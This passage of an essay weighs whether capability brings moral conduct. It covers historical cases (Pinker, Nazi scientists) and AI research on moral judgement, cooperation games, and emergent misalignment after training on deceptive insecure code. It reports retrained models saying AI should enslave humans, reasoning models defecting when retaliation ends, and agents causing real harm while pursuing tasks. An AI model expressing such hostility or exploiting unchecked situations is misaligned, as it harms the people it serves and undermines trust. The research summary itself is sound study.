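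The decline in violence doesn't match the timing of the rise in intelligence test scores well. Murder rates in Europe fell enormously between the late Middle Ages and 1900, before the recorded rise in scores began. In the United States, the murder rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980 while scores were rising. Besides better reasoning, Pinker credits stronger states, trade, the growing influence of women, and the spread of travel and books. Many of these changed together, so it is very difficult to tell how much of the decline is due to better reasoning. Richer and safer countries also have better schools, so peace may have raised the scores.

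### The statistics of war

Pinker's claim about war is even more controversial. The great powers have avoided a world war since 1945, which could mean that people have learned something or that they have been lucky. The largest wars are rare, so even a long peace provides little evidence that people have learned. If such wars broke out at random, once every 50 years on average, the chance of 70 years without one would be *e*<sup>−70/50</sup>, or about 25%, even if the risk of war never fell.

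Aaron Clauset (2018) made a much more careful calculation using records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He estimated that the peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from a lucky run. A real change would also take a long time to show up in these figures, so Pinker could still be right.

Critics also dispute whether to count deaths or measure the share of people who die. A war that kills 1% of 100 million people leaves a million dead, while one that kills 0.5% of 8 billion leaves 40 million dead. The second war poses half the risk to each person but kills forty times as many. Pinker mostly uses shares, which makes sense for judging how safe a person is. The number of dead also matters for judging how much harm people do with their intelligence, since greater knowledge gave people nuclear weapons.

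### Scientists and Nazis

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses history to argue that intelligence and goodness tend to go together. He accepts that a brilliant mind could care only about paperclips, but thinks such a mind would take some effort to produce. He proposes replacing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent, with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He calls the Second World War an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful people.

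Dung reports Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazism, and mentions Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Dung allows that intelligence may have helped the others see what was wrong with Nazism, which is compatible with his defence of the orthogonality thesis.

There are more exceptions than these examples suggest. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, campaigned for Hitler and against "Jewish physics". Wernher von Braun, who designed the V-2 rocket, was an SS officer, and concentration camp prisoners built his rockets. Of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates.

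Aaronson acknowledges that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but says they were mostly mediocrities who resented better scholars. That may be true of many of them, but people judging them today know they were Nazis and may rate their scholarship lower because of it. Aaronson says Martin Heidegger was the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi, yet many philosophers consider Heidegger one of the most important thinkers of the twentieth century.

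The scientists are also an unfair sample because so many of them were Jewish or had Jewish families. A 1933 law drove Jewish professors out of German universities, and people don't need unusual intelligence to oppose a government that wants to get rid of them. Suppose that 10 of 20 great physicists are Jewish, and that 3 of the other 10 support the Nazis. Then 15% of all the physicists are supporters, but 30% of those the party would have accepted are. The Nazis won 37% of the vote in July 1932, so in this invented example the physicists who could have joined the party are much closer to other Germans in their support for it.

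The war was also a poor test. The Soviet Union did much of the fighting against Germany under Stalin, who had murdered a great many of his own people, including scientists. The Allies might have won with their factories, oil and soldiers even if the cleverest physicists had stayed in Berlin.

The list of educated perpetrators is no fairer as evidence, because governments choose lawyers and administrators to run their ministries. The men who organise a state's crimes will therefore usually be well educated, like its other senior officials. At Nuremberg, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the leading Nazi defendants. They averaged about 128, against a general average of 100, and Hermann Göring scored 138. These scores refute the claim that high intelligence guarantees goodness, unless "high" means above 138. But they don't show that intelligence made anyone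 more likely to become a Nazi, because ministers in most governments would presumably score well.

To make a fair comparison, researchers would need intelligence scores from before the Nazi Party came to power for Germans it would have accepted as members. They could then count how many at each level of intelligence joined, resisted or did nothing. People's motives would still be uncertain, since an able young official might have joined because he believed in the cause or because he wanted a promotion.

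## What do AI systems show about capability and moral conduct?

Psychologists can't raise a person's intelligence and watch what happens to their character, but AI researchers can come closer. They can compare dozens of language models of different sizes, give one model more time to reason, or retrain it and ask the same questions again. Myers and Everett found that many people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. The evidence is more favourable to this belief when models are asked to judge a dilemma than when they have something to gain by behaving badly.

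### Judging accidents

The largest comparisons of moral judgement use the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. Participants imagined a self-driving car that couldn't avoid an accident, and chose who it should spare. Researchers estimated how much weight people gave to nine features, such as age, the number of lives at stake and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. A weight of 0.5 for age means being young rather than old raises the chance of being spared by 50 percentage points.

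Researchers can estimate the same nine weights for a language model and calculate its distance from the human average:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m stands for the model's weights and h for the human ones. A distance of zero would mean perfect agreement.

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models and found that larger ones tended to agree more with people. Among the open models, whose sizes are public, the rank correlation between size and distance from human judgments was −0.54. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of those with 8 billion or fewer had distances of 1.1 to 1.6. Newer models weren't reliably closer. One update to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model doubled its distance from 0.8 to 1.6.

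*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, and found a stronger rank correlation of −0.73 between model size and distance from human judgements. Distance fell roughly in proportion to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to human judgements. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models designed to reason step by step before answering were also closer, and this advantage was larger among small models.

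But agreeing with the average person isn't the same as being right. The participants gave some preference to the young (0.5), people of high social status (0.3), the physically fit (0.2) and women (0.1). If a model matched every other human preference but showed none of these four, its distance from the participants' preferences would be √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.62, which is no better than the closest model that bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested. Yet many people would consider its judgements better than the average participant's. Takemoto also points out that the participants were mostly from Western countries.

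The result also depends on the test. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used a survey based on the theory that moral judgements rest on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. He found that more capable models differed more from a representative human sample. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored 13 models on Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning and found that no measure of language ability reliably predicted a model's stage. With so few models, it could easily have missed a moderate link.

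More capable models may also be no better at standing by their moral judgements. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how nine models responded to misleading pressure. Models that knew more facts were better at resisting pressure to change a factual answer (a rank correlation of −0.78 between knowledge and giving in), but no better at resisting pressure to change a moral one (0.03). This seems consistent with models gaining knowledge without gaining moral conviction. However, the models agreed with the supposedly correct moral answers only about half the time even before being pressured, so some of the questions may not have had a clear answer to defend.

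### Giving and cooperating

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a public goods game. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a common fund, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of those 100 points, so a selfish player keeps them. But if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200.

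Li and Shirado compared four ordinary models with versions of them, or closely related models, that reason at length before answering. They ran each game 100 times with each model.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game | Average gift in the dictator game (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50 → 42 |
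| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41 → 32 |

The reasoning models cooperated less in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude still cooperated almost every time after reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

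"Greed" is also too strong a word for these results. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it gave away more than a quarter of its points in the dictator game, where a greedy player would give nothing. It may have treated the prisoner's dilemma as a textbook problem with a known answer. The reasoning models showed no sign of cruelty either, although the games gave them little opportunity. They could take points from another player only as a punishment for bad behaviour, and o1 did this less often than GPT-4o. When a player had taken points from somebody else, GPT-4o gave up points to punish that player 98% of the time, and o1 did so 59% of the time.

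o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than how much they reason, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. When they made it write out 15 steps before deciding, its rate of contributing to the common fund fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and answer again cut the rate by more than half. The request to reflect may have hinted that the first answer was wrong, and because nearly all the first answers were cooperative, any change would reduce cooperation. But random answers can't explain the result with 15 steps, because they would have lowered the rate only to 50%.

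Reasoning models also hurt themselves by cooperating less when they played one another repeatedly. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But over ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. The higher-scoring students in Proto and colleagues' study avoided this mistake.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a longer game with seven players, all copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, players chose how many of their 20 tokens to contribute and whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The instructions didn't give them a goal. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7, and the other three ordinary models contributed about 14 or 15. The researchers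 defined free riders as players who gave 5 tokens or fewer, and found none among these four models. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of its decisions counted as free riding.

However, another reasoning model, o3-mini, became more generous as the researchers let it reason more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The trend is uncertain because the last figure comes from a single run of the game, but it does not support the idea that more reasoning always produces more selfishness.

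### Newer models

Later experiments make the contrast between reasoning and ordinary models look less important. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. All the newer models almost always defected when they played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so defecting followed the instructions and shows little about what the models would do if left to choose.

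The same models cooperated much more when cooperation served their own interests. In a single game they gained on average only 7% of what full cooperation would have added to their scores. This rose to 59% when they played the same partner repeatedly, and to 80% when they could sign contracts that rewarded players for cooperating. They usually gave their own advantage as the reason for cooperating. GPT-4o had cooperated most without such incentives but gained least from these arrangements.

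*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which models were instructed to cooperate and lost nothing by helping. Some of the more capable models cooperated less than weaker ones, although they understood the task. They cooperated more when they received tiny rewards for helping.

A model's developer may affect its moral conduct more than its capability does. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were similarly good at coordinating with a partner and at thinking several moves ahead. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability.

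Some of these figures aren't directly comparable. The largest models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while most of the smaller ones also played against one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its partners do. A safer comparison is how often each model cooperated just after its partner had. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%, so the difference between them doesn't come only from having different partners.

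The games had a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round but never in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have applied the usual reasoning about last rounds. Which explanation is correct would matter a great deal if a model became powerful enough to ignore retaliation.

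Games played for points don't show how an agent behaves when it has real tools and a difficult job. In 2026 some very capable AI agents caused real harm while pursuing tasks people had assigned them. Investigators' accounts do not describe cruelty, and the harm looks more like a side effect of pursuing the task, as we would expect from the argument about instrumental convergence.

### Developers train models to behave

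Before releasing a language model, a developer first trains it to predict text, which produces what researchers call a base model, and then trains it further to answer questions helpfully and avoid harmful ones. Companies usually spend more effort on their most capable models, and they may hold back a model that behaves badly. So if the most capable released models behave best, this may be because of how developers trained and selected them rather than because they are more capable.

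Training could hide a harmful effect of capability. Suppose weak base models score 50 out of 100 for good conduct, while strong ones score 40 because their greater capability makes their conduct worse. If developers then add 10 points to the weak models through training and 30 to the strong ones, the weak models will score 60 and the strong ones 70. A researcher who tested only the released models would wrongly conclude that capability improves conduct.

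Takemoto's results on moral judgement are open to this objection because he preferred models that developers had trained to follow instructions. He had good reason to, since base models often give unusable answers. He also allowed for each model's family and release date, but neither measures how much a developer did to shape the model's moral judgements.

The few comparisons with base models suggest that both size and later training affect moral judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) found that base models did much worse on a test of moral judgement than the chatbots made from them. The researchers could also get better answers from base models without teaching them the correct ones. With this method, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored about 12 percentage points higher than one with 8 billion. Larger models therefore seem to pick up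 more moral knowledge from human writing, and later training seems to make them use it. These results are weaker evidence about moral motivation than about moral knowledge.

The cooperation figures are harder to explain by capability alone. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. Both companies were trying to build more capable models, so if capability determined cooperation, the two rates should have moved in the same direction. Affonso thinks differences in training are responsible, but outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish enough about their methods.

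A cleaner experiment would be to train models of several sizes on the same texts, give them all the same further training or none, and compare their conduct. Even that would show only how capability affects conduct in machines that learn from human writing.

### Making a model worse

Researchers can change a model's values and watch its capability, instead of making it more capable and watching its values. Betley and colleagues did something like this in 2025, almost by accident. They trained GPT-4o further on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how this kind of training makes a model give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, about power, harm and society. For example, the retrained GPT-4o sometimes said that AI should enslave human beings. Researchers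 call this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version on similar code in which the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a computer security class. That version didn't become hostile to people. So learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause the change, and the deception in the original examples seems to have mattered.

It is less clear how far the models' other abilities changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that a loss of ability can look like misalignment on the usual tests. A damaged model may recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine because it has lost information about the safe one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) provides better evidence. It found that models learned their new task before they became misaligned. In most cases, the researchers could avoid the misalignment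 by stopping the training early, and the models kept over 90% of their performance on the task. This supports the view that skill and values are separable, because two versions of a model can be about equally good at a task when only one expresses contempt for people. But the evidence concerns one narrow skill, not general ability.

The same study found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and the problem was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). Other researchers have produced misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. One of their methods changed the model only through a tiny add-on. In the drowning example, a kind agent and a hostile one differed by a single minus sign. Real models are far more complicated, but a small change can apparently greatly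 change the values they express while leaving them able to converse fluently.

A model can express a cruel aim without having one. Retrained models often still refuse direct requests for help with something harmful, which would be surprising if they were committed to doing harm. They may have learned to write in the voice of a bad character, which is a reason not to describe them as sadists, although their medical advice could still harm someone who followed it.

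Training a model in one bad habit can give it many others, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that a designer can adjust each value separately. One explanation is that, in human writing, a person who secretly sabotages customers' work usually has other faults as well, so training a model to imitate the sabotage may lead it to imitate those faults too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The internal changes seen when a model answered questions like those in its training overlapped considerably with those seen when it answered unrelated questions. They could also use the model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which answers would go bad.

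These clusters are loose, however. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often behaved badly in different ways. A developer who tested a retrained model only for talk of ruling the world could therefore fail to notice that it had become dishonest.
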